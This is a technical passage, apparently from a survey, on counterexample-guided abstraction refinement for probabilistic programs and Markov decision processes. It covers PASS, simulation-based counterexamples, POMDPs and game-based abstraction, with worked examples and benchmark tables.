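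Predicates over x and y define the blocks. In *PASS*, Hahn, Hermanns and colleagues describe a tool that computes the finite abstraction with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a formula containing arithmetic has a solution. The solver can determine from the guards and updates which blocks a command connects, so PASS never needs to build the concrete model.

### Carrying a scheduler over to the concrete model

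The counterexample in this method is an initial block paired with a scheduler of the quotient that reaches F from that block with probability above p. Its concretization is a scheduler for the concrete model. In each concrete state, this scheduler picks the command that the abstract scheduler picks for the block containing the state, provided that the command is available in the state and leads to the same blocks with the same probabilities. Otherwise, the run stops in that state without reaching F.

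An initial block may contain many initial states, each of which gives a different concrete Markov chain. The counterexample is realizable if the probability of reaching F exceeds p in at least one of these chains.

In the running example with p = 0.6 and the blocks {s0}, {s1, s2}, {t} and {F}, one counterexample is the scheduler that picks a in {s1, s2} and b in t. It reaches F with probability 1 in the abstract model. In the concrete model, half of the runs go to s1, where a is available, and all of them reach F. The other half go to s2 and stop there, because x + y = 2 and the guard of a fails. The concrete probability is therefore 0.5, which makes the counterexample spurious.

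The model is still unsafe, because a scheduler that picks a in s1, b in s2 and b in t reaches F with probability 1. No memoryless scheduler of the quotient corresponds to it, since such a scheduler must pick the same command in both s1 and s2. Picking b in both also gives an abstract probability of 1, but the runs in s1 then stop, so the concrete probability is again 0.5. Both of the quotient's memoryless counterexamples are therefore spurious.

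A spurious counterexample rules out one scheduler but doesn't show that the model is safe, so the loop has to refine the abstraction and check again.

### Testing one path at a time

With five states, it is easy to calculate the concrete probability of 0.5 directly. For a program with infinitely many states, PASS lists the abstract paths to F, most probable first, and asks the solver about each one. An abstract path records the block, the command and the update at every step. The updates matter because paths through the same blocks can differ in whether the concrete model can follow them. The four most probable paths of the first counterexample show this:

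| Update of a in s0 | Rest of the abstract path | Probability | Concrete path |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | a to F | 0.25 | s0, s1, F |
| x + 1, y + 1 | a to F | 0.25 | none |
| x + 1 | a to t, b to F | 0.2 | s0, s1, t, F |
| x + 1, y + 1 | a to t, b to F | 0.2 | none |

The first two paths visit the same blocks. If the abstraction recorded only the blocks, they would form a single path with probability 0.5. The solver would find a concrete path for it and accept the whole 0.5, when only 0.25 is real.

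To test a path of k steps, PASS writes a trace formula, which contains a separate copy $X_i$ of the program's variables for every point on the path:

$$I(X_0) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k} B_i(X_i) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\bigl(g_i(X_i) \wedge X_{i+1} = E_i(X_i)\bigr) \;\wedge\; F(X_k).$$

Here $I$ describes the initial states, $B_i$ the block at position $i$, $g_i$ the guard of the command taken there, $E_i$ its update, and $F$ the bad states. A solution is a concrete path that takes the same updates through the same blocks as the abstract path. If the formula has no solution, the abstract path is spurious.

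Computing the weakest precondition backwards from F gives the same answer. For the second path in the table, the last state must satisfy x = 2 and y = 1. The last update raised both variables by one, so the state before it had x = 1 and y = 0. The first update also raised both by one, so the initial state would need x = 0 and y = −1. The program starts at (0, 0), so the path is spurious. For the first path, the same calculation ends at x = 0 and y = 0, which is the initial state.

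Every update has a fixed probability, so any concrete version of an abstract path has the same probability as the abstract path. The solver therefore only has to check whether a concrete path exists, without calculating any probabilities.

### Paths that start in different states

If the program has several initial states, adding up the probabilities of the realizable paths can overstate the danger. Suppose x may start as any integer from 0 to 10, and the solver has confirmed three paths. The first has probability 0.4 and requires x ≤ 3 at the start, the second has 0.3 and requires x ≥ 6, and the third has 0.25 and requires x ≥ 2. Their probabilities add up to 0.95, but no starting value allows both the first and second paths. The highest total for any single starting value is 0.65, which occurs when x starts at 2 or 3 and allows the first and third paths.

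Finding the best initial state is a weighted MAX-SMT problem. An ordinary SMT solver looks for values that satisfy every formula it receives, whereas a MAX-SMT solver looks for the values that satisfy formulas with the greatest total weight. Here the formulas are the weakest preconditions $e_1, \dots, e_n$ of the paths, and the weights are the paths' probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$m = \max_{s} \sum_{i:\; s \text{ satisfies } e_i} p_i,$$

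where $s$ ranges over the initial states in the initial block. A spurious path has a precondition that no initial state satisfies, so it adds nothing. With one initial state, as in the running example, $m$ is simply the sum of the realizable paths' probabilities.

### When the test can stop

A counterexample with loops has infinitely many paths, so the checker needs to know when it has tested enough of them. Let ε be the part of the abstract probability of reaching F that the listed paths don't cover. Hermanns and colleagues prove two conditions:

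- If m > p, the counterexample is realizable.
- If m + ε ≤ p, the counterexample is spurious, because it would stay within the threshold even if all the remaining paths were real and started in the best initial state.

If m lies above p − ε but no higher than p, the checker can't decide yet. Suppose the three paths above belong to a counterexample with an abstract probability of 0.97, so that m = 0.65 and ε = 0.02. The counterexample is realizable for p = 0.6 and spurious for p = 0.7. For p = 0.66 it is undecided, because the missing 0.02 could raise the total above 0.66.

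In the running example, the four paths in the table cover 0.9 of the abstract probability of 1, so m = 0.45 and ε = 0.1. The counterexample is spurious because m + ε = 0.55, which is below 0.6. Dehnert and colleagues' survey states this condition in a form that counts the confirmed paths twice. Applied literally, that form would give 1 here instead of 0.55 and leave the case undecided however many paths the checker added.

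Adding enough paths makes ε arbitrarily small, but this doesn't always lead to a decision. If p = 0.5 in the running example, the concrete probability equals the threshold and the counterexample is spurious. But because of the loop in t, any finite list of paths leaves out some real paths and some spurious ones, so m stays below 0.5 and m + ε stays above it.

PASS avoids this kind of endless search with a user-set limit C. It tests paths until either the confirmed ones refute the property or it has found C spurious ones, in which case it refines the abstraction. It may therefore refine before it has proved the counterexample spurious, and the counterexample may be realizable. Refining early takes extra time but can't produce a wrong verdict, because a finer quotient is still a sound abstraction and a real violation will show up again in a later round.

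### New predicates from spurious paths

PASS also uses the solver's proof that a path is impossible to decide how to split the blocks. It cuts the trace formula in two at some point along the path and looks for a Craig interpolant, a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that both parts share. These variables describe a single program state at the cut, so the interpolant can serve as a new predicate.

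In the second path of the table, the first step leads to x = 1 and y = 1, and the second step requires x + y ≤ 1. The formula x + y > 1 follows from the result of the first step and contradicts the requirement of the second. Adding it as a predicate separates s2 from s1, which is the split the example needs. The next quotient has a scheduler that picks a in {s1}, b in {s2} and b in {t}. Its three most probable paths have probabilities 0.32, 0.25 and 0.2, and the solver confirms them all. Their total of 0.77 exceeds 0.6, so PASS can now report a real violation.

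Hermanns and colleagues explain interpolation with a program called Cycle. A counter i starts at 0, and N is a fixed integer greater than 2. As long as i is below N and the variable "bad" is false, each step raises i by one with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it leaves i unchanged and sets "bad" to true if i = N − 1. The property to check is that "bad" becomes true with probability at most 0.3. The true probability is 0.1, because the 0.1 outcome changes nothing until i reaches N − 1, where the next step either sets "bad" to true or ends the loop by raising i to N.

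The first abstraction uses the predicates i = 0, i < N and "bad", and the paper gives its probability of reaching a bad state as 1.0. The most probable path raises the counter twice and ends in the bad block, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its trace formula has no solution, so the path is spurious. Without it, only 0.19 of the abstract probability remains, which is less than 0.3, so the counterexample is spurious too. To find a new predicate, PASS splits the formula after the first step. The first part gives i = 1 and N > 2, so i < N − 1. The second part requires the next step to bring i to at least N, so i ≥ N − 1. The interpolant i < N − 1 separates the last value of the counter from the earlier ones, and with this predicate the next check proves the property.

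The figures for the first abstraction don't match the program as printed. Raising i leaves "bad" false. A quotient built as the paper defines it therefore has no such path into the bad block, and its maximum is already 0.1. The interpolation is still correct, because a counter at 1 can't reach N in one more step.

Removing one spurious path may leave similar ones in place. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that after a refinement with interpolants, paths of other lengths may still lead to error states and require further rounds. In a program with loops, each round may remove only the paths with one particular number of iterations, and on an infinite model the rounds may never end. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (Esparza and Gaiser, 2011) addresses this with widening, which extrapolates from a few iterations to a statement about all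 of them. The paper shows that widening can find loop invariants (facts that hold in every iteration), which are difficult to find with predicate abstraction.

Sometimes every listed path is real but m is still too low because the paths start in different states. PASS then splits the initial block. In the example with x from 0 to 10 and p = 0.7, the best initial states, x = 2 and x = 3, allow the first and third paths but not the second, which requires x ≥ 6. An interpolant such as x ≤ 5 separates these states from those that allow the second path. Hermanns and colleagues call this choice heuristic because it isn't guaranteed to remove the counterexample.

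### PASS and PRISM on network protocols

Hermanns and colleagues compared PASS with PRISM on models of network protocols. PRISM calculates probabilities on the full state space. The table gives running times in seconds, with a limit of two hours.

| Model and property | PRISM | PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless LAN, back-off limit 5, counter reaches 3 | 93 | 72 |
| Wireless LAN, back-off limit 6, counter reaches 3 | 302 | 88 |
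| Wireless LAN, back-off limit 6, counter reaches 6 | 2,024 | 306 |
| The same, with a longer maximum sending time | over 7,200 | 311 |
| Retransmission protocol, file length 16, up to 3 retransmissions | 5.4 | 9 |
| Retransmission protocol, file length 32, up to 5 retransmissions | 12 | 21 |
| Retransmission protocol, file length 64, up to 5 retransmissions | 26 | 91 |
| Retransmission protocol, any file length above 16, up to 5 retransmissions | infinite model | 5 |
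| Sliding window protocol, sent packages outnumber received ones | infinite model | 87 |

In the wireless LAN protocol, a station that detects a collision waits for a random time before sending again, and a back-off counter determines how long the wait can be. Raising the counter's limit from 5 to 6 increases the full model from about 5.2 million states to 12.6 million. For the property that the counter reaches 3, the abstraction has about 34,000 states with either limit. States with higher counter values don't lie on the most probable paths to the target, so refinement does not need to separate them.

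For the first property tested on the retransmission protocol, which resends lost pieces of a file, nearly every detail of the model seems to matter, and the final abstraction is about as large as the model itself. PASS therefore doesn't reduce the state space, and it still has to run eight or nine rounds of refinement. For another property of the same protocol, which doesn't depend on the file's length, PASS proves the result for every length above 16 at once, using fewer than 1,000 abstract states. PRISM would need a separate check for each length.

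The sliding window protocol numbers its packages without an upper limit, so its state space is infinite too. For a window of size four, PASS proved that the probability that sent packages ever outnumber received ones by more than three is at most 3%.

The quotient's final upper bound agreed with PRISM's result in all the finite cases, but this may not hold for other models. PASS has several automatic modes, which start from different predicates, and the published times are for the best mode in each case. A user who doesn't know which mode to choose may have to wait longer.

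A definite verdict from PASS, either "safe" or "unsafe", holds for the concrete program as well as the abstraction if the solver and the numerical calculations are correct. The verdict does not show whether the program's probabilities match those of a real network.

### Abstracting the structure of a program

*Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the path-by-path test but builds a different abstraction. The states of its MDP are locations in the program text, and the statements between them are treated as labels, without regard to what they do. Random choices keep their probabilities, but a test such as "C > 0" becomes a free choice for the scheduler, because the abstraction ignores the value of C. The maximum probability of reaching the end of the program in this MDP is an upper bound on the probability that the actual program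 ends and violates its requirement.

Their main example starts with X = 0 and an arbitrary value of C. A coin flip either sets C to 0 or leaves it unchanged. Then, while C is positive, each round of a loop lowers C by 1 and, with probability 0.5, adds 1 to X. X must be 0 at the end. If C starts at a positive number n, the program violates this requirement with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches 0.5 as n grows.

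The first bound is 1, because the scheduler can leave the loop at any time and always reach the end. This is too high because it includes the probability of traces (sequences of statements) that are safe or impossible. One safe trace sets C to 0 and skips the loop, leaving X at 0. An impossible one sets C to 0 and then enters the loop as if C were positive. Interpolation generalises each of these traces to a family, for example all traces in which X never increases after the program has set it to 0. Removing both families leaves no trace in which the first coin flip sets C to 0, and the bound falls to 0.5.

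Li and colleagues prove that removing traces in this way doesn't change the true probability of a violation, as long as every violating trace remains. Coin flips don't change the variables, so whether a trace violates the requirement doesn't depend on probability. Unmodified tools for non-random programs can therefore do the refinement, and a standard MDP algorithm calculates the bound.

Here too, violating traces may require different initial values. Suppose a program violates its requirement after heads only if X ≤ 0, and after tails only if X > 0. The two violating traces have a total probability of 1, but each initial value of X allows only one of them, so the true probability of a violation is 0.5. For p = 0.75, the loop would find the same false counterexample in every round, because both traces are real violations and the loop can't remove either. Li and colleagues solve this by splitting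 the initial condition into X > 0 and X ≤ 0, which lowers the bound to 0.5.

One version of their algorithm is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever the probability of a violation exceeds the threshold. It examines the shortest traces first, stores the violating ones and never examines them again. Any violation of an "at most p" threshold has a finite counterexample, and a program has only finitely many traces of each length, so the algorithm eventually stores all the traces it needs. But the problem is undecidable in general, and the loop may run forever on a program that meets its requirement.

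The tool solved 55 of 68 verification tasks with a limit of 500 seconds, compared with 22 for cegispro2, which searches for loop invariants, and 4 for PSI, which computes exact probabilities. On one task, the tool proved a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ in half a second, while cegispro2 took 1.5 seconds to prove the same bound. PSI took 491 seconds to calculate the exact value, about 1.27 × 10⁻⁹.

The comparison partly reflects the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues selected programs with features such as unbounded loops, which PSI can't handle. Cegispro2 did better than the new tool on some simple loops with very many iterations. It solved one with 100 million iterations in 18 seconds, while the new tool ran out of time. Li and colleagues didn't test PASS because its input format is hard to convert.

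The results also show how large path-based counterexamples can become. For one program that violates its requirement with probability 1, the tool needed 43,888 traces and almost seven minutes to refute a threshold of 0.99. Another counterexample contained 229,944 traces.

### What is missing when the model is a network

Both methods need the model in program form, because they build the trace formula and the weakest preconditions from its guards and updates. MAX-SMT requires those preconditions, and interpolation requires a proof that a path is impossible. A network that only returns samples provides none of these. The remaining steps, checking the quotient and listing its most probable paths, use only the abstraction, but its transition probabilities must first be obtained in another way.

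With access to the weights, a solver can decide whether some noise values make the network follow an abstract path, provided that the sampler has the form $s' = f(s, a, \varepsilon)$ and the formula for $f$ is simple enough. But proving that such noise exists doesn't determine the path's probability, which is the probability of drawing suitable noise at every step and may be 0.2 or 10⁻⁹. In a guarded-command program the proof would be enough, because the updates on the path have known probabilities.

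A network that returns a Gaussian causes a problem even earlier, in the definition of concretization. The scheduler of the quotient picks one lifted distribution for each block, and a concrete run continues only from states with exactly that distribution. Many states of a program share a distribution because they execute the same command, but a network's probabilities usually change a little with every change in the state, so hardly any state in the block would match. Nearly every run would stop at once, and the test would reject counterexamples that describe the model's behaviour almost perfectly. A usable test for such a network has to allow a range of probabilities.

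Refinement doesn't require formulas if the network returns explicit probabilities over a finite set of outcomes. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a method for networks that produce a sequence one token at a time. The method builds a Markov chain from the network's output and prunes some transitions. Each round ranks the pruned transitions by the probability of reaching their starting state times the probability pruned there. It then restores the highest-ranked transitions, expands the chain beyond them and runs PRISM again. The loop ends when the probability of reaching the chain's low-probability state is small enough or when it reaches its limit on rounds. No solver has to decide whether a path is possible, because the uncertainty comes from missing transitions, not merged states.

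This method doesn't work with a pure sampler, which gives no probabilities to rank. A single run that follows a path proves that the path is possible, but sampling can't prove that a path is impossible. An outcome with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent calls. A path that never appears in the samples may be spurious or just rare, so a checker that relies on samples needs a statistical test in place of the solver's proof.

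## Counterexamples that are decision processes with a simulation relation

PASS tests the paths of a counterexample one by one. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) check the whole counterexample, which is a small MDP, by testing whether the concrete model can match each of its steps. They chose an MDP because they wanted to check more than a single probability threshold and found simpler forms too weak.

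### Why the simpler forms fail

The properties are written in safe-PCTL, the safety fragment of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). PCTL can combine and nest probability bounds, as in "with probability at most 0.01, the robot enters a state from which some scheduler crashes it with probability above 0.5". In safe-PCTL, the bounds have the form "at most p" or "less than p" and may be joined by "and" and "or".

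As explained earlier, refuting "less than p" can take infinitely many paths, so finite path sets are not enough.

Tree-like models can contain loops, but only single cycles connected to each other in a tree. They are sufficient counterexamples for a large class of properties in the verification of non-probabilistic systems. Chadha and Viswanathan give a four-state Markov chain for which they are not sufficient. State q1 can move to q2 or q4, q2 can return to q1 or enter the bad state q3, and q4 always moves to q2. A run reaches q3 with probability 1, which violates the property that this probability is less than 1.

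A tree-like counterexample would have to reproduce all the chain's probabilities, since leaving any out would lose some of the runs that reach q3. In the last cycle before q3, each state has only one successor other than q3, so the cycle can't contain a copy of q1, which needs two. It also can't contain a copy of q2, which needs a copy of q1 as its successor, or a copy of q4, which needs a copy of q2 as its successor.

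Markov chains fail as counterexamples for a different reason. Suppose q0 has two actions. One leads to q1 with probability 3/4 and to q2 with probability 1/4, and the other has these probabilities reversed. The property is "the next state is q1 with probability less than 3/4, or the next state is q2 with probability less than 3/4", where each half is true only if it holds under every scheduler. One action violates the first half and the other violates the second, so the MDP violates the property. A Markov chain that violated it would have to move to q1 and to q2 with probability at least 3/4 each, which is impossible because the probabilities would sum to more than 1. The counterexample must therefore keep both actions. The same is true if both bounds are "at most 0.7", because two probabilities above 0.7 also sum to more than 1.

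The objection hardly affects plain reachability thresholds:

| Property | Finite set of paths | Tree-like model | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching F is at most p | always exists | always exists | always exists |
| Probability of reaching F is less than p | may not exist | may not exist | always exists |
| Any safe-PCTL property | may not exist | may not exist | may not exist |

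For "at most p", the only drawback of path sets and trees is their size. Chadha and Viswanathan note that their own method also returns a Markov chain for both kinds of threshold.

### Simulation between two states

A counterexample in their framework is a pair (E, R), where E is an MDP that violates the property and R is a simulation relation that shows how the abstraction can match E. The probabilities in a distribution of E may add up to less than 1, in which case the run stops with the missing probability.

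R is a simulation if any two related states satisfy the same propositions and the second can cover every distribution of the first. A distribution $\mu'$ covers $\mu$ if

$$\mu(A) \le \mu'(A) \quad \text{for every closed set } A,$$

where a set is closed if it contains every state related to one of its members.

Suppose state u of E moves to v1 with probability 0.5 and to v2 with 0.3, and state u′ of the abstraction moves to w1 with probability 0.4 and to w2 with 0.6. The relation links v1 to both w1 and w2, but v2 only to w2. Then u′ covers u, because the 0.5 for v1 can be matched with 0.4 from w1 and 0.1 from w2, and the 0.3 for v2 can be matched with another 0.3 from w2. If u instead moved to v1 with probability 0.1 and to v2 with 0.7, u′ would not cover u, because only w2 can cover v2 and its probability is only 0.6.

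If one MDP simulates another, it violates every safe-PCTL property that the other violates. The concrete model is therefore unsafe if it simulates the counterexample.

### Generating a minimal counterexample

The algorithm starts with a copy of the abstraction. For each transition in turn, it sets the probability to zero, checks the model again, and keeps the change if the model still violates the property. At the end it deletes the unreachable states. The relation R links each remaining block to its original.

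In the running example with p = 0.6 and the blocks {s0}, {s1, s2}, {t} and {F}, the counterexample depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove actions. If it tries to remove action a in {s1, s2} before action b, it ends with a single path that goes from {s0} to {s1, s2} with probability 1, then to {t} with 0.8, and then to {F} with 0.8, for a total of 0.64. If it tries b first, it keeps both transitions of a and ends with a probability of 0.9. Chadha and Viswanathan leave the search for a good order to future work.

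Either result is minimal, meaning that removing any further transition would eliminate the violation. Finding a minimal counterexample takes polynomial time, but deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete. Size is measured by the number of states, transitions, digits in the probabilities and pairs in R.

The proof uses the exact cover problem, which asks whether some sets from a given list of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once. The MDP moves to each element with equal probability, the scheduler picks a set containing that element, and every set leads to the bad state. To violate the bound "less than 1", a counterexample must keep every element and at least one set containing it, so the smallest counterexample keeps the fewest sets that cover all the elements.

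Even approximating the smallest size is hard. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of about $2^{\log^{1-\varepsilon} n}$ of the smallest size, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial.

### Checking it against the concrete model

The checker tests whether the concrete model simulates E, where a block can only match concrete states inside it. It first relates each block to all the concrete states inside it. In each round, it removes the states that can't cover the block's distributions under the relation from the start of the round. The counterexample is invalid if a block loses all its states or if the initial concrete state is removed. If a round removes nothing, the counterexample is valid.

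Because each concrete state belongs to only one block, covering reduces to one inequality for each block $b$ in the counterexample:

$$\mu(b) \;\le\; \sum_{q \in R(b)} \mu'(q).$$

Here $R(b)$ contains the states of $b$ that are still in the relation. The whole check takes time of order $n^2m^2$ for a concrete model with $n$ states and $m$ transitions.

In the running example, each state in the block {s1, s2} must move to t with probability at least 0.8. State s2 does, but s1 moves to t with probability only 0.5, so the checker removes s1. In the next round, s0 must move to the remaining states of the block with probability 1. It moves to s2 with probability only 0.5, so the counterexample is invalid.

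This test can reject a counterexample that Hermanns and colleagues' scheduler test accepts. For p = 0.4, the algorithm produces the same path, and the simulation check rejects it again. But the path's scheduler, which picks b in both blocks, has a probability of 0.5 in the concrete model, which already proves a violation. Simulation requires the concrete model to match the whole counterexample, whereas the scheduler test only requires the part that the concrete model can match to have a probability above p. The stricter check needs an extra round of refinement here but can't cause a false alarm.

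### What the refinement removes

A failed check identifies a block and a distribution that none of the states just removed from that block can cover. The refinement splits every block that this distribution leads to into the states still in the relation and the rest. It may also split the failing block, separating the states just removed from the others. In the running example, it separates s2 from s1, the same split that PASS finds by interpolation.

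Chadha and Viswanathan don't prove that refinement removes the spurious counterexample, and they point out that ordinary CEGAR doesn't guarantee this either. In their non-random example, an abstract path goes through the block {q5, q6} to {q7, q8} and then to a bad state. No state in the path's first block leads to q6, and q5 can't continue to the bad state. Splitting {q5, q6} removes the path through {q6}, but the path through {q5} remains because {q7, q8} is still one block.

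They prove instead that each refinement eliminates at least one simulation relation contained in the counterexample, meaning one way of matching E to the abstraction. Any version of the counterexample that survives is still spurious. Every round splits at least one block, so the loop must terminate if the model is finite.

For properties with only "at most" bounds, they also describe a check that unrolls the counterexample into a tree step by step and can stop as soon as the unrolled part proves a violation. This check may be faster if the tree is shallow.

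Chadha and Viswanathan implemented none of this and report no experiments. They expect that large models would need symbolic algorithms, which handle sets of states at once. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems*, implemented a refinement loop based on simulation for a different problem, checking whether a specification simulates a system made of several components. When the check fails, the counterexample is a tree with random branches, and they show that simpler structures aren't enough.

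### Partially observable models

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the scheduler sees only observations, which may be misleading, and must choose actions based on the history of observations and actions. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2017) adapts both safe-PCTL and the simulation relation to this setting. It attaches the observation to each state and merges only states with the same observation, so that the abstract scheduler has the same information as the concrete one.

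For each action and target block, their abstraction takes the highest transition probability of any state in the source block. These maxima may come from different states, so they can add up to more than 1. They still give a sound upper bound, which is required for a "safe" verdict.

They use finite sets of paths as counterexamples instead of MDPs. Such a set is always enough because their properties have a fixed horizon. The checker adds up the probabilities of all concrete paths that follow the abstract ones. If the total is within the threshold, it searches backwards from the end of the paths for blocks that inflate the probability. It then sorts the states of such a block by their probability of making the next move and splits the list at the point that lowers the estimated total most.

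Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method on a POMDP with 23 states and a threshold of 0.45 on the probability of failure within 20 steps. The first abstraction has four blocks and gives a counterexample with probability 0.4875. One block groups a state that fails with probability 0.5 with states that fail with probability 0.25, and the abstraction uses 0.5 for all of them. Separating that state lowers the probability of the counterexample's paths to 0.369. After one more split, the third counterexample has a probability of about 0.4845 and is real, so six blocks are enough to prove the violation. The paper proves that the loop always ends with a correct answer, but it tests the method only on this example and leaves a full implementation to future work.

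### From finite blocks to continuous cells

Chadha and Viswanathan assume a finite concrete model, so applying their check to a neural transition model means extrapolating from their inequality. An advantage of the inequality over a test that requires identical distributions is that a state may have a higher probability than the counterexample requires. This leeway disappears if the counterexample's probabilities add up to 1, because no state can exceed one of them without falling short of another, and only exact matches would pass. The counterexample must therefore leave some probability unassigned, for example by lowering each of its probabilities slightly while keeping the total above p.

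The lower bounds of an interval MDP provide such a counterexample. By definition, the transition probabilities of every state in a cell are at least as high as these bounds. If some choice of actions reaches F with probability above p using the lower bounds alone, the network violates the threshold, and no further check is necessary.

However, these bounds can be very low. Suppose a cell contains the numbers from 0 to 1, and from x the network returns a Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation 0.5. The bad region starts at 1.5. The probability of entering it is 0.16 from x = 1 but only 0.0013 from x = 0, so a counterexample that must hold for every state in the cell can guarantee a probability of no more than 0.0013.

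The original check is less strict because it needs only some states of each block to pass. If the counterexample requires a probability of 0.1, the states from about 0.86 to 1 remain. The preceding cell must then reach this narrow strip with the required probability, although the abstraction included only the probability of reaching the whole cell. Chatterjee, Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar's earlier method for stochastic games requires every concrete state in a block to match. Chadha and Viswanathan object that this rule rejects counterexamples that are sufficient evidence of a violation.

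With several dimensions and a real network, the remaining states can form an irregular region, and the next round needs the probability of landing in it. The termination proof also fails, because it relies on each round removing at least one of finitely many states. A practical version could keep only smaller boxes in which every state provably passes. A "valid" verdict would still prove that the network violates the property, but "invalid" might only mean that the boxes were too coarse. For a sampler, the checker can only estimate the right-hand side of the inequality, and extending the estimate from one state to the rest of the box requires a further assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant.

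## Game-based and menu-based abstraction

With p = 0.6 and the blocks {s0}, {s1, s2}, {t} and {F}, PASS has to reject a spurious scheduler and split a block before it can prove that the running example is unsafe. This is because the quotient treats two kinds of choice alike. The choice between b and c in t is a real choice for the scheduler, but the choice between a and b in {s1, s2} exists only because the abstraction doesn't record which of the two states the run is in. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* assigns the two kinds of choice to different players of a game. The game gives separate lower and upper bounds on the minimum and the maximum probability, so it can refute a threshold without a test for spurious counterexamples.

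### How the game works

The abstraction is a stochastic game, a model with random moves and two players who choose in turn. Each round starts in a block:

1. The state player picks a concrete state in the block.
2. The action player picks an action available in that state.
3. A random draw from the action's lifted distribution determines the next block.

The state player's move represents information that the abstraction leaves out, and the action player's move represents a choice in the model itself. (Kwiatkowska and colleagues call these players player 1 and player 2.) A strategy is a rule that determines all of one player's choices. Once both players have a strategy, only the random moves remain, so the game has a single probability of reaching F.

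The game is usually much smaller than the model because the state player doesn't need a separate option for every concrete state. If two states in a block have the same set of lifted distributions, the state player's choice between them makes no difference, so the game combines them into one option.

Each player may try to lower or to raise the probability of reaching F, which gives the game four values. The action player's goal determines whether a value concerns the model's minimum or its maximum probability. The state player's goal determines whether the value is a lower or an upper bound. If $\sigma$ is a strategy of the state player, $\alpha$ is a strategy of the action player and $p^{\sigma,\alpha}$ is the resulting probability of reaching F, then

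$$\inf_{\sigma}\inf_{\alpha}\, p^{\sigma,\alpha} \;\le\; P^{\min}_M(F) \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma}\inf_{\alpha}\, p^{\sigma,\alpha},$$

$$\inf_{\sigma}\sup_{\alpha}\, p^{\sigma,\alpha} \;\le\; P^{\max}_M(F) \;\le\; \sup_{\sigma}\sup_{\alpha}\, p^{\sigma,\alpha}.$$

These bounds hold because the concrete model corresponds to a state player who always names the run's actual state. Letting the player name any state in the block can only lower the probability when the player minimizes it, or raise it when the player maximizes it.

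A checker computes each value by value iteration, with one variable per block. For the lower bound on the maximum, the equation for a block $B$ is

$$x_B = \min_{s \in B}\; \max_{a}\; \sum_{B'} P(s,a,B')\, x_{B'},$$

where $a$ ranges over the actions available in $s$ and $x_F = 1$. The other three values use the same equation with a different combination of minimum and maximum.

In a small example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the model's minimum probability is 15/19, about 0.79, and its maximum is 18/19, about 0.95. The game places the minimum between 0.7 and 0.89 and the maximum between 0.89 and 1. An abstraction that mixes the two kinds of choice gives the range 0.7 to 1 for both.

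### The running example as a game

In t, a minimizing action player picks c, which gives t the value 0, and a maximizing action player picks b, which gives it the value 1. If $x_t$ is the value of t, then the value is 0.5 + 0.5$x_t$ from s1 and 0.2 + 0.8$x_t$ from s2. The state player picks between these two numbers:

| State player | Action player | From s1 | From s2 | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
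| minimizes | minimizes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| maximizes | minimizes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| minimizes | maximizes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| maximizes | maximizes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum therefore lies in [0.2, 0.5], which contains the true value of 0.35, and the maximum lies in [1, 1]. Because the lower bound on the maximum exceeds 0.6, the game refutes "at most 0.6" on the original four blocks, without enumerating paths or splitting blocks.

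The action player's strategy is also a usable counterexample. It picks a in s1, b in s2 and b in t. No memoryless scheduler of the quotient can express this violating scheduler, but the game can, because the action player moves after the state player and can react to the state.

The game is no better than the quotient for proving a model safe. If both players maximize, it doesn't matter who makes which choice, and the upper bound on the maximum equals the quotient's. The game also has no advantage on a Markov chain, such as a learned model that includes the agent's policy. In the reduced example, where t has no action b, the action player never has more than one option, so the game gives the same range as the quotient, 0.2 to 0.5, and the threshold 0.4 remains undecided.

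A coarser partition can make the game uninformative too. Suppose s0 joins the other two states in a block {s0, s1, s2}. From s0, the run stays in this block with probability 1, so a minimizing state player can keep it there forever by choosing s0 in every round. The game then bounds the minimum only to [0, 0.5] and the maximum only to [0, 1]. The upper bound on the minimum stays at 0.5 because a maximizing state player gains nothing by choosing s0 and does best with s1.

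### A partition made by hand

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the method on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device joining a network choose its own address. The device picks an address at random and sends four probes to check whether another device is using it. If it receives a reply that the address is taken, it picks a new one. Messages can get lost, so the device may end up with an address already in use.

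The hand-chosen partition replaces each address with one of two labels, "fresh" or "in use", and counts the devices that a message hasn't yet reached without recording which ones they are. With 8 existing devices and 64 addresses, the full model has 838,905 states and the abstraction has 881. The number of addresses doesn't affect the size of the abstraction. The game bounds expected times as well as probabilities. For the minimum expected time to finish, the bounds are 8.11 and 8.22 seconds, and the true value is 8.14.

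Although the bounds on the probability of success look equally tight, they leave a wide relative range for the probability of failure, which a safety requirement would limit. The minimum probability that the device obtains a fresh address is between 0.99993776 and 0.99999984, and the true value is 0.99998722. The maximum probability of failure is therefore between 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the upper bound is almost 400 times the lower. For a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the result would be inconclusive, although the true value of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ violates it.

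### Refining where the strategies disagree

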